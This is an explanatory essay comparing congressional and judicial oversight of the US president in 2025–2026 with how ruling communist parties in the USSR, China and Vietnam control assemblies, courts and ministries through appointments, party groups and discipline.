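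The way parties choose candidates shows why. In 1938 Roosevelt's supporters backed a challenger to Smith in the Democratic primary, the election in which a party's voters pick its candidate. Smith won and later investigated Roosevelt's agencies. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, was in a weaker position in 2025. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised to appear before the committee every quarter if needed. By December, Democrats were complaining that he had not appeared for seven months. Point of Order's *Can State Legislatures Compensate for the Absence of Congressional Oversight?* (2025) notes that Cassidy faced a primary challenge in 2026 and seemed unwilling to press the matter. Cassidy had the same legal powers as any other chair, but he might have lost his seat if he had used them.

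Polarisation makes rebellion less likely because fewer members disagree with a president of their own party. Kriner and Schickler add that members who do disagree may still put the party first. They were writing in 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and it was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Devin Nunes, who led the House inquiry, had secretly met White House officials to share intelligence with the people he was supposed to be investigating.

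### Congress in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second term began with unified Republican government in January 2025, after one Biden term. Given MacDonald and McGrath's findings, a four-year gap should produce no clear surge in hearings, but any that were held might well concern the Biden years.

*Restoring America Through Oversight* (2025), by the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee, counts 54 hearings, 26 transcribed interviews and nine depositions that year. It gives most prominence to Biden's mental decline and his aides' use of a machine to sign documents. Other targets included Biden's environmental spending, Democratic mayors and governors, and the police in Washington, D.C. The majority also took credit for helping to pass a law that made $9.4 billion of the new administration's spending cuts permanent. This is the sort of oversight that MacDonald and McGrath describe, in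 which a committee helps the president reverse earlier decisions. *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, criticizes Congress for spending much of 2025 on partisan disputes or on relitigating what the previous administration had done.

Officials of the new administration faced less scrutiny. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Fulbright had used against Johnson, held two full hearings with administration witnesses in 2025, according to Raw Story's *‘Made some lame excuse’*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post.

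The most successful rebellion concerned Jeffrey Epstein, a wealthy financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Members of both parties wanted the government's files on him. Any member of the House Oversight Committee can propose a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, during a formal hearing, and the Democrats needed only a few Republican votes for a majority. House Oversight Democrats' *Republicans’ Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), an April staff memo, reports seven successful motions and 18 subpoenas since July 2025, all against the wishes of the Republican leadership. Republicans proposed four of the seven motions.

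The targets were less threatening to the president than those totals suggest. Only two of the motions were directed at the Trump administration. One was for the Justice Department's Epstein files, and the other was for testimony from Pam Bondi, who was no longer attorney general by the time of the memo. Most of the rest concerned Epstein's associates and former officials, including Bill and Hillary Clinton.

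To stop the motions, the committee's leaders then replaced many hearings with "roundtables", informal sessions at which witnesses do not testify under oath and members cannot propose subpoenas. By 17 April the full committee had not held a formal hearing since 4 March, the day it voted to subpoena Bondi. The memo is partisan, but it quotes a Republican subcommittee chairman, Glenn Grothman, who confirms part of its account. He opened a roundtable by explaining that a formal hearing would have allowed members to make motions on unrelated subjects, and added that both parties were guilty of this.

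Elinson's emphasis on rules fits these events well. Republicans who disagreed with their leaders had a motive to act, and the committee's procedure gave them the means. When the leaders stopped holding the meetings at which members could use that procedure, the dissenters could do much less about their disagreement. Democrats could still send letters. House Democrats' *100 days of High Costs, Chaos, and Corruption* counts more than 300 letters and demands in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, but officials can generally ignore a letter from the minority. Rapallo (2026) proposes ways to give the minority more power.

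### Courts under unified government

Levinson and Pildes doubted that federal courts could replace the checks that Congress stops using, even though judges keep their posts whatever their party's leaders think of them. Courts rely on the other branches to obey their rulings, fund their work and leave their powers intact, and one party in control of both can retaliate more easily than two rival parties can. A party that stays in power also appoints judges who agree with it. Strong judicial review may therefore be possible "only when least necessary", under divided government, when the elected branches already check each other.

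The years 2025 and 2026 are a good test. Republicans held the presidency and Congress, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices, including three chosen by Trump. At first, doubts about these checks seemed justified. On 27 June 2025, the Court limited federal judges' power to block presidential policies nationwide (Malay Mail, 2026). Soon afterwards, Dwyer (2025) concluded in *Supreme Court's expansive view of presidential power is 'solidly' pro-Trump* that the conservative justices had little willingness to stand in the president's way.

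The next term, which ended in June 2026, was much more mixed. The table lists the main rulings on Trump's powers, based on summaries in Bomboy (2026), *The Supreme Court in Review*, and AP's *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (2026).

| Case | Question | Vote | Result for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* | Can the president impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law? | 6–3 | Lost |
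| *Trump v. Slaughter* | Can the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will? | 6–3 | Won |
| *Trump v. Cook* | Can the president remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continues? | 5–4 | Lost |
| *Trump v. Barbara* | Can an executive order deny citizenship to children born in the country to parents there unlawfully or temporarily? | 6–3 | Lost |
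| *Mullin v. Doe* | Can courts review the end of protected status for Haitians and Syrians on non-constitutional grounds? | 6–3 | Won |

The tariff ruling refutes Levinson and Pildes's remark if the remark means that courts cannot stand up to a unified government. Tariffs were central to Trump's economic policy, and the justices struck them down while his party held both chambers. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists the majority as the three liberals, John Roberts, and two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump’s power* reports that Trump responded by calling justices who had ruled against him disloyal. The Court still ruled against him on citizenship months later.

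As with the Epstein subpoenas, the coalition in the tariff case consisted of the minority and a few members of the majority. But Gorsuch and Barrett had less to fear than a House Republican, because primary voters couldn't remove them and a chair couldn't stop them from voting.

The citizenship case was closer than its result suggests. Six justices found the order unlawful, but Brett Kavanaugh did so only because he thought it violated a statute. The Court divided 5–4 on what the Constitution requires, so one vote decided whether a future Congress could narrow the right by changing the statute.

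The Court also removed a check within the executive branch. Since 1935 it had allowed Congress to protect the heads of certain agencies from dismissal without good cause. It overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that all six Republican appointees joined the decision. The law limits each party to three of the Federal Trade Commission's five seats, and members serve fixed terms. Protection from dismissal had therefore let members of the opposing party keep some influence after their party lost an election, but a president can now remove them without good cause.

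Scholars disagree about how to assess the term overall. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) calls it a series of "significant, though not uniform, victories" for the administration. In Harvard Law School's (2026) collection of faculty opinions, Nancy Gertner objects to the yearly effort to present an abnormal Court as normal. Cohen and Bogage (2026), in *Supreme Court takeaways*, note that the justices advanced a long-standing Republican project by weakening independent agencies but limited the president's control over trade and monetary policy.

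A weaker version of Levinson and Pildes's claim seems right. The Court was willing to block particular policies, but it strengthened the president's control over the executive branch, where a unified government already has the fewest internal opponents. Levinson and Pildes's reasoning also suggests that judges become more willing to rule against a governing party as it loses its power to punish them, and Trump's approval had fallen below 40% by the autumn of 2026. The rulings alone cannot show whether that influenced any of the justices.

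Even a bold court is an incomplete substitute for Congress. It has to wait for someone with a legal grievance to sue, and it cannot open a general inquiry into waste or incompetence. It is also slow. Trump began to impose the tariffs soon after taking office, but the Supreme Court did not decide *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* until 20 February 2026, more than a year into his term. Because the ruling interpreted a statute, Congress could still pass a law giving him the power he had claimed.

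### What should change in January 2027?

The Democrats who won both chambers in November have promised many investigations. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) mentions the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the war with Iran and the Trump family's business interests. *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) adds immigration officials and reports that the White House has already dismissed the plans as "sham investigations". The new majority does not take over until January, so the only evidence for now is these promises and the record of earlier Congresses.

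That record suggests a substantial increase. In MacDonald and McGrath's fullest model, the coefficient for a chamber that opposes the president is 0.382 on a log scale, which multiplies expected hearing days by e^0.382, or about 1.47. A change from settled unified government to divided government would then bring about 47% more hearing days, with a statistical uncertainty of roughly 16% to 85%. Their data end in 2010, and the parties have moved further apart since. That should make the increase larger, based on Kriner and Schickler's findings, and an unpopular president should attract still more inquiries, based on Parker and Dull's. An increase is more likely in the House than in the Senate, where Parker and Dull found no effect, and the Brookings figures suggest that letters will increase more than hearings.

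A shortage of staff may limit what the new majority can do. Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that divided government usually brings more hearings, but not in committees with too few staff. A chair who wants to investigate a department needs staff to read the documents. One former staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of a hearing took perhaps 100 hours of preparation.

A subpoena does not guarantee an answer either. Several of Trump's officials refused to appear before House committees in 2019 and 2020. After the election, a White House official reminded Democrats that the administration still controls the federal government. Bondi refused to comply with a subpoena that members of her own party had voted for, so officials may be even less willing to cooperate when only Democrats demand it.

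## How does a communist party direct state organs that remain legally distinct?

An American president can rely on Congress only while the president's party wins elections and enough of its members stay loyal. A ruling communist party has more secure control because it chooses the people who run each state organ, gives them instructions and punishes them for disobedience, and voters cannot replace it with a rival. The assembly, the cabinet and the courts still have their own offices, staff and legal powers. Communist constitutions never promised to separate powers, so the party's control over these organs does not undermine a constitutional separation of powers.

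### One power, many organs

Under the Marxist–Leninist doctrine of unified state power, state power belongs to the people and is indivisible. The people exercise it through a supreme assembly, which sets up a government, courts and prosecutors and divides the work among them. These organs are subordinate to the assembly and may not overrule it. The doctrine drew partly on the Paris Commune of 1871, whose delegates both made laws and carried them out. The Bolsheviks wrote the doctrine into Soviet Russia's first constitution in 1918.

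The Soviet constitution (Supreme Soviet of the USSR, 1977) followed the same plan. Under Article 2, the people exercised power through elected councils called soviets, and all other state bodies were accountable to these councils. China's supreme assembly is the National People's Congress (NPC), which has almost 3,000 delegates and meets for about ten days a year. Its Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws during the rest of the year. The president signs those laws but has no veto, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide to the Chinese legislature.

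Some checks that Americans take for granted are therefore missing by design. Chinese courts never annul statutes because they have no power to do so. The NPC has more legal power than any other state organ and can check the others by refusing a bill, a budget or a nominee. Yet the full NPC has never voted down an item on its agenda, even though a communist constitution seems likely to produce the kind of overbearing legislature that Madison saw in Virginia.

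These constitutions also mention the party, but give few details about its role. Article 6 of the Soviet constitution made the Communist Party the "leading and guiding force" of society and the nucleus of all state organisations. It gave the party the task of setting home and foreign policy but didn't say how, and nothing in the constitution showed that the party picked ministers. The article also required party organisations to work within the constitution. In practice it ruled out competing parties, as Deseret News' *Article 6 is key to communist rule* explained in 1990. The encyclopedia entry *Constitution of 1977* calls the document "a curious mixture of fact and fiction" and counts Article 6's account of who led the country among the facts.

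China has changed its legal wording on party leadership several times. *China's State Organizational Structure*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, notes that the 1975 constitution defined the National People's Congress (NPC) as under the party's leadership. The 1982 constitution dropped that phrase and kept party leadership in the preamble. Party leadership returned to the main text in 2018, and Article 3 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires all lawmaking to adhere to party leadership. The party controlled the NPC throughout, so the changes are better evidence of how openly leaders wanted to state their control than of how much control they had.

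One reason party leaders keep the assembly, rather than abolishing it and issuing orders themselves, is that party decisions bind only party members, while laws bind everybody. The party's newest rules for its provincial, city and county committees require each committee to turn party positions into local laws through legal procedures (Xinhua, *中共中央印发《中国共产党地方委员会工作条例》*, 2026).

### Control of appointments

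Most of the party's other instruments depend on the nomenklatura, its list of reserved posts. Each party committee has its own list. Under the *Rules of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (1986), the Central Committee appointed "leading functionaries" between party congresses. Its Secretariat mainly chose officials and checked that they carried out party decisions. In China, the equivalent principle is that "the Party manages the cadres", or officials. It covers practically all but the lowest ranks, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023).

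In a Chinese city, a standing committee of nine to eleven party leaders chooses candidates for state posts and recommends them to the state bodies that have the legal power to appoint them. At least two-thirds of the committee's members must attend a meeting that decides an appointment, compared with half for other business. The members themselves have to please the higher party committee, because it decides who sits on the standing committee and can normally move or replace up to half of them during a term.

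The party rarely has to threaten officials because it controls their promotions. A judge who annoys the city's leaders may keep the post but never get a better one. Parties in democracies also reward loyal people with jobs, but an American official dropped by one party can look for work with the other, while a Chinese official has no second party to turn to.

Control of appointments thus gives officials a motive to follow the party, much as a primary election does for an American senator, but the party's control covers judges, auditors and legislators at once.

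### Instructions from inside

An official who owes a post to the party may still not know what it wants in a particular case, so party groups inside state bodies provide direction. In the Soviet Union, party members formed a group in any elected state body that had at least three of them. The group was meant to carry out party policy there, guided by an outside party committee. Each ministry also had an ordinary party organisation for its staff, which checked whether the ministry was following party directives. It had to inform the party of shortcomings, whatever the rank of the person responsible, so a minister's subordinates could report him to his party superiors.

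The Chinese party wrote a similar device, the party group, into its constitution at the congress where Mao Zedong secured his position as supreme leader. JIIA's *Research Group on 'China' FY2021-#3* (2022), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, describes how these groups spread through the central government's departments after the party took power in 1949. A state organ's own leaders usually run its party group. In a Chinese city, for example, the mayor normally directs the government's party group and is also a deputy secretary of the city's party committee. The mayor therefore knows the people who make the committee's decisions and was probably present when they made them.

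At national level, the party groups report to the Politburo, made up of the party's top two dozen or so leaders, and to its smaller Standing Committee. Xinhua's *CPC leadership holds meeting to review report on work of state institutions* (2026) describes a meeting on 30 January at which the Politburo reviewed the past year's work of the party groups in the NPC Standing Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet), the main political advisory body, the Supreme People's Court and the top prosecutors' office. The Politburo praised all five and approved their plans for 2026. Legally, the cabinet and the court answer to the NPC, which hears their reports when it meets in March, but by then the Politburo has already approved their plans for the year.

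### Supervision from outside

The party runs its own departments alongside the state organs. The Soviet Central Committee had a large staff that organised how its decisions were carried out and checked that they were. The Chinese Central Committee has an Organization Department for personnel and a Publicity Department for the media, among others. A state agency in one of these fields legally answers to the cabinet, but it also has to satisfy a party department, which can take any disagreement to the party's leaders.

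Departments are less useful when ministries quarrel, so Chinese leaders often set up a leading small group, which brings the heads of several agencies together under a senior party figure. In a book on the party's institutions, Tsai (2026) argues that these groups coordinate departments with different interests and limit their room to bargain. The most important groups have become central commissions.

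The party has never published an official list of the commissions. In *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, Hope, Johnson and colleagues relied on a Chinese online encyclopedia, which names ten. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and the country's president, heads five of them. The commissions have no legal means of enforcement, and no outside body oversees them. Ministries obey because the commissions' members outrank the ministers in the party.

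China's National Audit Office, for example, belongs to the cabinet, and the NPC approves its head. Since 2018 the party has also had a Central Auditing Commission, which Xi heads and which directs the auditors' work. If the auditors found waste in a project he favours, they would have the legal means to expose it, but doing so would embarrass the head of the commission that directs them.

Political-legal committees are party bodies that do for criminal justice what the commissions do for other fields. They oversee the police, prosecutors and courts together, although prosecutors are supposed to review the work of the police, and courts the work of prosecutors. The central one also has a role in legal policy. Its deputy secretary-general, Teng Jiguo, set out the government's legal plans at a press conference in May 2026 alongside officials from the legislature and the justice ministry, according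 to 冯 and 齐's report for the state news agency, *开创法治中国建设新局面*. He promised better coordination between party regulations and state law. How far such committees decide individual verdicts is a separate question that depends on how courts behave in practice.

The local party committee connects all these bodies through their leaders. Under the 2026 rules, its members generally include the leaders of the local government and the heads of the local people's congress, the court and the prosecutors' office. They hear the same discussion and must carry out the same decisions. Xinhua's text also requires the committee to support these organs in working "independently" and "in concert". Under unified state power, an organ is independent if it does its own share of the work, and nobody expects it to oppose the others. The two requirements are therefore compatible, though an American reader may find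 them contradictory.

### Discipline and an office with two names

Democratic centralism, the principle on which communist parties organise themselves, binds members who disagree with a decision. In its Soviet version, all leading party bodies were elected, but the minority had to submit to the majority, lower bodies had to follow higher ones, and every member had to accept strict discipline. Members could argue openly until their organisation reached a decision. After that they had to carry it out, and organising a faction against it broke party rules. Penalties ranged from a warning to expulsion. The rules provided for a hearing and an appeal, but the appeal went to a higher party body, not to a court.

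China's 2026 rules for local committees follow the same pattern. A member who disagrees with a decision must carry it out, but may keep that opinion and report it to a higher party organisation. The rules are stricter about public remarks. When committee members inspect a local project, even the personal opinions they express must agree with the committee's decisions and the central leadership's policy.

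The meeting's rules give disagreement some protection. The party secretary must speak last, presumably because colleagues who hear the secretary's opinion first are likely to repeat it. If members differ widely on an important question, they should postpone the vote and investigate further. These rules try to preserve independent judgment, but they are limited because the secretary also sets the agenda and reserves no part of it for the opposition.

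This protection applies only within the party. Members can take objections to higher party bodies, but not to another organ with the power to act on them. A Chinese court president who loses an argument in the party committee cannot go back to the court and rule the other way without breaking party discipline. In Washington, by contrast, a Republican who disagreed with party leaders about the Epstein files could vote with Democrats for a subpoena.

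The office that enforces discipline has two names. It punishes party members for breaking party rules as the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, a party body, and investigates public officials under state law as the National Commission of Supervision, a state body. Pekingnology's *China's top legislature set to have sweeping power* describes them as the same organ. Officials can hold a title in each. Zhang Fuhai, a speaker in *Press conference on guiding principles from fifth plenary session* (2026), is deputy secretary of the party commission and deputy director of the state one. Another speaker came from the Party School, which is also the National Academy of Governance.

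Formally, the NPC elects the supervision commission's director and could refuse a candidate. But the commission's staff also serve as the party's discipline body and take their direction from the party, so the legislature's power over the commission gives it little control over the party body. An official under investigation gains nothing from the legal distinction either, because under the 2026 rules party discipline is stricter than the law and comes before it. The party can therefore punish an official for conduct that no court would punish.

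Senior party members have a large say in choosing everyone else, but they can also lose their own positions through party discipline. In February 2023, 203 full members of the Central Committee attended its second plenary session, according to the communiqué in 中科院合肥物质科学研究院's *机关党支部理论学习参考* (2023). Only 162 attended the fifth session in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Some absences are due to death or illness, but investigations and expulsions probably account for much of the fall.

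### How Li Qiang became premier

Li Qiang's appointment as premier, the head of China's cabinet, involved most of these instruments. The NPC appointed him in March 2023, nearly a year after party leaders began to discuss the appointment. The table combines the official account in Xinhua's *How China forms new leadership of state institutions, top political advisory body* (2023) with the legal procedure that NPC Observer sets out.

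| Date | Step | Who could lawfully have refused? |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | Xi and other leaders hold more than 300 private interviews about future party leaders, and also ask about candidates for state posts | No state organ has a role yet |
| September 2022 | The Politburo discusses candidates for state posts | Politburo members, within the party |
| After the October 2022 party congress | Party leaders draw up a list and review it | Senior party leaders, within the party |
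| 28 February 2023 | The Central Committee approves the list and recommends it to the NPC's Presidium, which runs the session | Central Committee members, within the party |
| 10 March 2023 | The NPC elects Xi president, and Xi nominates Li | Delegates could have rejected Xi, and Xi could have nominated somebody else |
| 11 March 2023 | The NPC votes on Li | Delegates could have rejected Li, but not voted for anyone else |

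For most of that year, only the party was involved in choosing the candidates. The Central Committee consulted China's minor parties and other outside groups, but it heard their opinions on the final list on 28 February, the same day it approved the list, so those opinions can hardly have changed much.

A state organ first had a legal opportunity to reject the party's list on 10 March. As president, Xi had the power to nominate a premier, and the constitution did not oblige him to follow the list. But he was also the party's general secretary and had conducted some of the interviews himself. Even if someone else had been president, that person would still have been a party member with a duty to carry out the Central Committee's decision.

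The Presidium legally nominates the chief justice, the chief prosecutor and the head of the supervision commission, among others, though not the premier. Gov.cn reports that Chen Xi, the party's senior personnel official, appeared before it on behalf of the Central Committee on 9 March. Xinhua's *Lists of candidates for Chinese premier, other leaders finalized for voting* (2023) openly attributes the candidates for the three legal posts to the Central Committee. The Presidium could have rejected these candidates, but its members in 2018, at the previous change of leadership, had included all the top party and state leaders, so a refusal would have required many of the people who approved the list to change their minds within days.

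That left nearly 3,000 delegates, a majority of whom could have rejected Li. The manufacturer designed the electronic ballot boxes to keep votes anonymous, but the paper ballot made objections conspicuous. At the 2013 session, delegates who approved of every candidate left the ballot blank and had to mark it only to vote no or abstain. NPC Observer thinks the design is probably still in use. Delegates can mark their ballots privately in booths at the back of the hall, but thousands of seated colleagues will see them get up and guess why.

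A delegate who doesn't mind the attention still has little reason to object. One vote won't change the result, and party members who recruited hundreds of others to object with them would be forming a faction. More than a third of the delegates are also party or government officials, whose next posts depend on the party. In the 2013 election for vice-president, the party's candidate received 2,839 votes and write-in candidates received six.

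Delegates do reject people when the party gives them a choice. The only posts with more candidates than seats are the ordinary seats on the NPC Standing Committee, which had 172 candidates for 159 seats in 2018. The 13 losers included military anti-corruption chiefs and officials whose careers had suffered from industrial accidents or scandals. Delegates evidently have their own opinions about officials, but they can choose only among candidates the party has already approved.

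The Central Committee meeting that chose the premier, who leads the cabinet, also settled who would become head of state and who would lead the legislature, the supreme court, the prosecutors and the anti-corruption agency. Madison had tried to keep departments from choosing one another's members, but here a single outside body chose all their leaders.

Laws take a similar route. The Standing Committee normally discusses a bill at three separate sessions, and between them one of the NPC's committees revises the text, taking account of the party leadership's views. Changhao Wei, the legal scholar who founded NPC Observer, told Tiezzi (2023) that the party has strengthened its requirement that the legislature ask for instructions on major issues. Party bodies under Xi have also reviewed some drafts directly. Legislators can still vote against the final version, but by then the party has had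 several opportunities to remove whatever it dislikes. *Activating the National People's Congress*, by Chen and Stepan, found that the process can even make the legislature bolder towards ministries, whose bills it sometimes blocks on the party leadership's behalf.

### Moving work from the state to the party

Since 2018, Chinese leaders have shifted a good deal of work from state bodies to party ones. A reorganisation that year created party commissions for auditing and law-based governance, and a leading group for education. It also turned older groups for foreign affairs, the economy and the internet into commissions. The party's Organization Department took over management of the civil service, and its Publicity Department took over regulation of the press and film from state agencies.

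A second reorganisation, in 2023, replaced coordinating bodies under the State Council with party commissions for finance and for science and technology. The premier, Li Qiang, heads the finance commission, so a cabinet's leader can keep directing work that moves to the party. But he now directs it as a party official, in a body whose decisions the NPC has no right to review.

The NPC had a small part in the 2023 changes. The Central Committee approved the whole plan and the list of state leaders on 28 February. On 10 March the NPC passed a decision on the part that concerned the State Council. The decision, published in Xinhua's *十四届全国人大一次会议关于国务院机构改革方案的决定* (2023), refers to the party's earlier approval and directs the State Council to uphold the party's centralised leadership. The party and the State Council published the complete plan on 16 March, three days after the session had ended,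 as 12371.cn's *中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》* (2023) shows. Delegates could have refused to reorganise the ministries, but they had no vote on the party commissions, because the NPC's legal supremacy over the state does not extend to bodies outside it.

More recently the party has focused on writing rules for its own bodies. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) reports that the Politburo reviewed regulations for the central commissions on 30 June 2025. According to the official summary, the commissions should not take over other bodies' functions. The Soviet party had a similar rule in 1986, which forbade its organisations to take the place of state ones. Both parties probably needed this warning because their officials tended to take over other bodies' work.

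Outsiders disagreed about the purpose of the 2025 regulations. Hope and colleagues wrote that Xi might have been tightening his control of the system, or other leaders might have been trying to bind him to formal procedures. They noted that the summary left out the usual references to Xi as the party's "core". The November 2026 rules for local committees use the phrase again, requiring the committees to uphold the authority of the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core". That makes the second interpretation less likely than it seemed in 2025. Even if other leaders were trying to bind Xi, the dispute would be about who directs the commissions, and the State Council would not recover the work it had lost.

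Other rules soon followed. In December 2025 the Central Committee issued revised regulations for party departments, with stricter political requirements, according to gov.cn. The next day the Politburo considered regulations on the party's leadership of law-based governance, according to CGTN's *CPC leadership holds meeting on 2026 economic work, regulations on law-based governance* (2025). The local committee rules came out in November 2026. *Xi urges advancing building of Party regulations, institutions* (2026) summarises an instruction from the same month in which Xi called rule-based governance the basic approach to governing the party.

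Written rules make the party's control more regular and easier for outsiders to study. They may also restrain local leaders, since a party secretary who overrides colleagues is now breaking a published regulation. But only the party can enforce that regulation. Colleagues can complain to the party committee one level up, which may discipline the secretary or do nothing. The heads of the local court and people's congress are normally members of the committee that the secretary leads.

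## What do assemblies and courts do under a ruling party, and when its control ends?

Local courts and people's congresses in China can do little to restrain a party secretary, yet ruling parties work hard to keep such bodies running. China has about 40,000 people's congresses with nearly 2.8 million delegates, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses* (2025), and it lets citizens sue government agencies. To find out why parties maintain these bodies, researchers have studied vote counts, delegates' questions and lawsuits. They have found several ways assemblies and courts help party leaders govern, but hardly any cases in which one of these bodies blocked something the leaders had decided to do.

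### How delegates vote

The best-known protest in the NPC, China's supreme assembly, came on 3 April 1992, when delegates voted on a plan to dam the Yangtze River at the Three Gorges. Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* reports 1,767 votes in favour and 177 against, with 664 abstentions and 25 delegates not voting. (Three Gorges Probe's *No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness* (2002) reports 644 abstentions.) Almost a third of the delegates declined to support a project that would force more than a million people to move. They did so even though, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China*, the government had tried hard to suppress the debate.

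These delegates had the legal power to stop the dam, and hundreds clearly doubted its merits, but they had few facts from anyone except its supporters. The Christian Science Monitor's *China Parliament to Back Controversial Dam Project* reported that the leadership had given the Ministry of Water Resources, the dam's keenest promoter, full control over publicity. Lu Qinkan, a government hydropower expert, told the newspaper that officials and the press had exaggerated the benefits and concealed the harm. A delegate who distrusted the ministry but could not prove it wrong might well have abstained, which may be why abstentions outnumbered votes against by nearly four to one.

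In March 2018 China's National People's Congress voted to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency, so that Xi Jinping could remain head of state after 2023. According to the South China Morning Post's *China ends presidential term limits*, 2,958 delegates voted in favour, two voted against and three abstained. One ballot was invalid.

Dissent has also declined on routine business. The table shows the share of delegates who voted against or abstained on three annual reports. The earlier figures come from Chen and Stepan, and the last column is calculated from the tallies in Changhao Wei's *NPC 2026 Collecting Documents Votes* (2026).

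| Report | 2002 or 2003 | 2015 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier's report on the government's work | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Finance ministry's budget report | 20% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Chief prosecutor's report | 27% | 12% | 1.3% |

Even when dissent was common, delegates directed it at officials below the top leaders. In 1998, when many delegates were angry about corruption in the legal system, the prosecutors' report drew 44% dissent, while the premier's reports got almost unanimous approval. Delegates could criticize prosecutors without appearing to question the party's leaders.

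In Table.Briefings' interview *The People's Congress has never rejected anything* (2025), Wei said that dissent had become rarer partly because the authorities now selected delegates more for their political loyalty. But a unanimous vote can also hide an earlier concession. The Los Angeles Times' *New Chinese Law to Give More Power to Congress* reported that when the party sensed strong opposition to a bill, it would withdraw and rework it to avoid an embarrassing vote. Hamilton similarly argued that a veto can restrain people who merely expect it. The party had more reason to worry about a bad vote in the 1990s, when a third of the delegates might object, than it has now. The fall in dissent has therefore probably also weakened delegates' influence on bills before they reach a vote.

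The NPC's Standing Committee has occasionally refused a bill. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji wanted to replace hundreds of local road tolls with a fuel tax, which required a change to the Highway Law. The South China Morning Post's *Snub for Zhu as fuel tax proposal rejected* reports that the committee voted 77 to 6 in favor, with 42 abstentions, leaving the bill one vote short of the 78 it needed. Some members worried about farmers, who would pay the tax on fuel for machines that never used a highway. The defeat also suited local officials, who collected the tolls. The committee passed the amendments later that year, according to *NPC drives through controversial highway tax amendments*. This delay of about half a year is the closest thing to a check on a senior leader in the modern record of Chinese lawmaking.

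### What delegates tell the leadership

Delegates who rarely refuse anything may still be useful for what they know. A party has trouble learning what annoys citizens when they can't vote it out and have reason to be careful about what they say to officials. Rory Truex studied whether NPC delegates provide this information, and summarises the findings in the *Conclusion* (2016) to *Making Autocracy Work*.

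Truex compared the proposals that delegates submitted between 2008 and 2012 with opinion surveys in their provinces, and found that delegates tended to raise issues that concerned people there. About half of a random sample of the opinions that delegates submitted in Hainan's provincial congress seemed to have some tangible influence on policy. None of the proposals in the Hainan data called for political reform.

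Voters cannot reward a national delegate for this work, since provincial congresses choose the NPC's members. The reward seems to come from the party. Delegates who kept their seats for the next term had submitted about 20% to 50% more public proposals than similar delegates who lost theirs, and each extra proposal was associated with a roughly 2% higher chance of staying. This is a correlation, so the hard-working delegates may have had other qualities that the party liked. Still, it fits Truex's description of the NPC as a "docile but useful parliament", and it suggests that the party wants delegates to bring it complaints about hospitals and roads as long as they don't challenge its rule.

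The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, was more sceptical, pointing out that no law passed in the previous 20 years had started as a delegate's proposal. Both findings can be true, because an agency may act on a delegate's complaint without changing the law. But Carnegie went too far in attributing every law to the State Council. Chen and Stepan count 13 of 50 legislative proposals between 2008 and 2013 as coming from the NPC's own bodies, and 22 of 52 in the following three years.

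There is better evidence from Vietnam on how individual delegates behave, because its National Assembly questions ministers on live television and has published the transcripts. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, coded all 776 questions that 162 of the 493 delegates asked in four of these sessions after the 2007 election. About 31% were critical, meaning the delegate passed a negative judgment on a minister, a ministry or the national government. During the economic crisis of March 2008, 58% of the 87 questions to the finance minister were critical.

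All the delegates had the same right to ask questions, but some used it far more than others. The central authorities in Hanoi had nominated some delegates, and provincial commissions the rest. Some served full time, while others attended only for the sessions. Full-time delegates with provincial nominations, who ran offices where voters could bring complaints, asked nearly three times as many questions as anybody else. Full-time delegates nominated by Hanoi were no more active than part-timers. Although the party had vetted everyone, a delegate's willingness to challenge a minister therefore depended heavily on who controlled that delegate's career.

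Delegates' questions in Vietnam's assembly had some effect. After delegates pressed a deputy prime minister about a Chinese company's bauxite mine, the party promised the assembly regular written reports on the project. But the assembly had never vetoed a law. When the leadership decided to merge a neighbouring province into Hanoi, many delegates attacked the idea in debate, but the leaders won by relying on the many members who never spoke. Two-thirds of delegates had asked no questions at all.

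### What publicity did to delegates

In a democracy, publicity usually gives legislators a reason to work harder, because voters can see what they do. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested whether the same is true in a one-party state. They worked with a popular Vietnamese online newspaper to create web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates, with each delegate's questions, speeches and a scorecard. The other delegates formed a comparison group.

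On average, the pages made no detectable difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical those questions were. But in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, where more people could see the pages because there were about eight internet subscriptions per 100 residents, delegates with a page asked about one question fewer than they otherwise would have, and the critical share of their questions fell by about 12 percentage points. These delegates also gave more speeches in debates on legislation, so they may have moved to an activity that was less likely to embarrass a minister.

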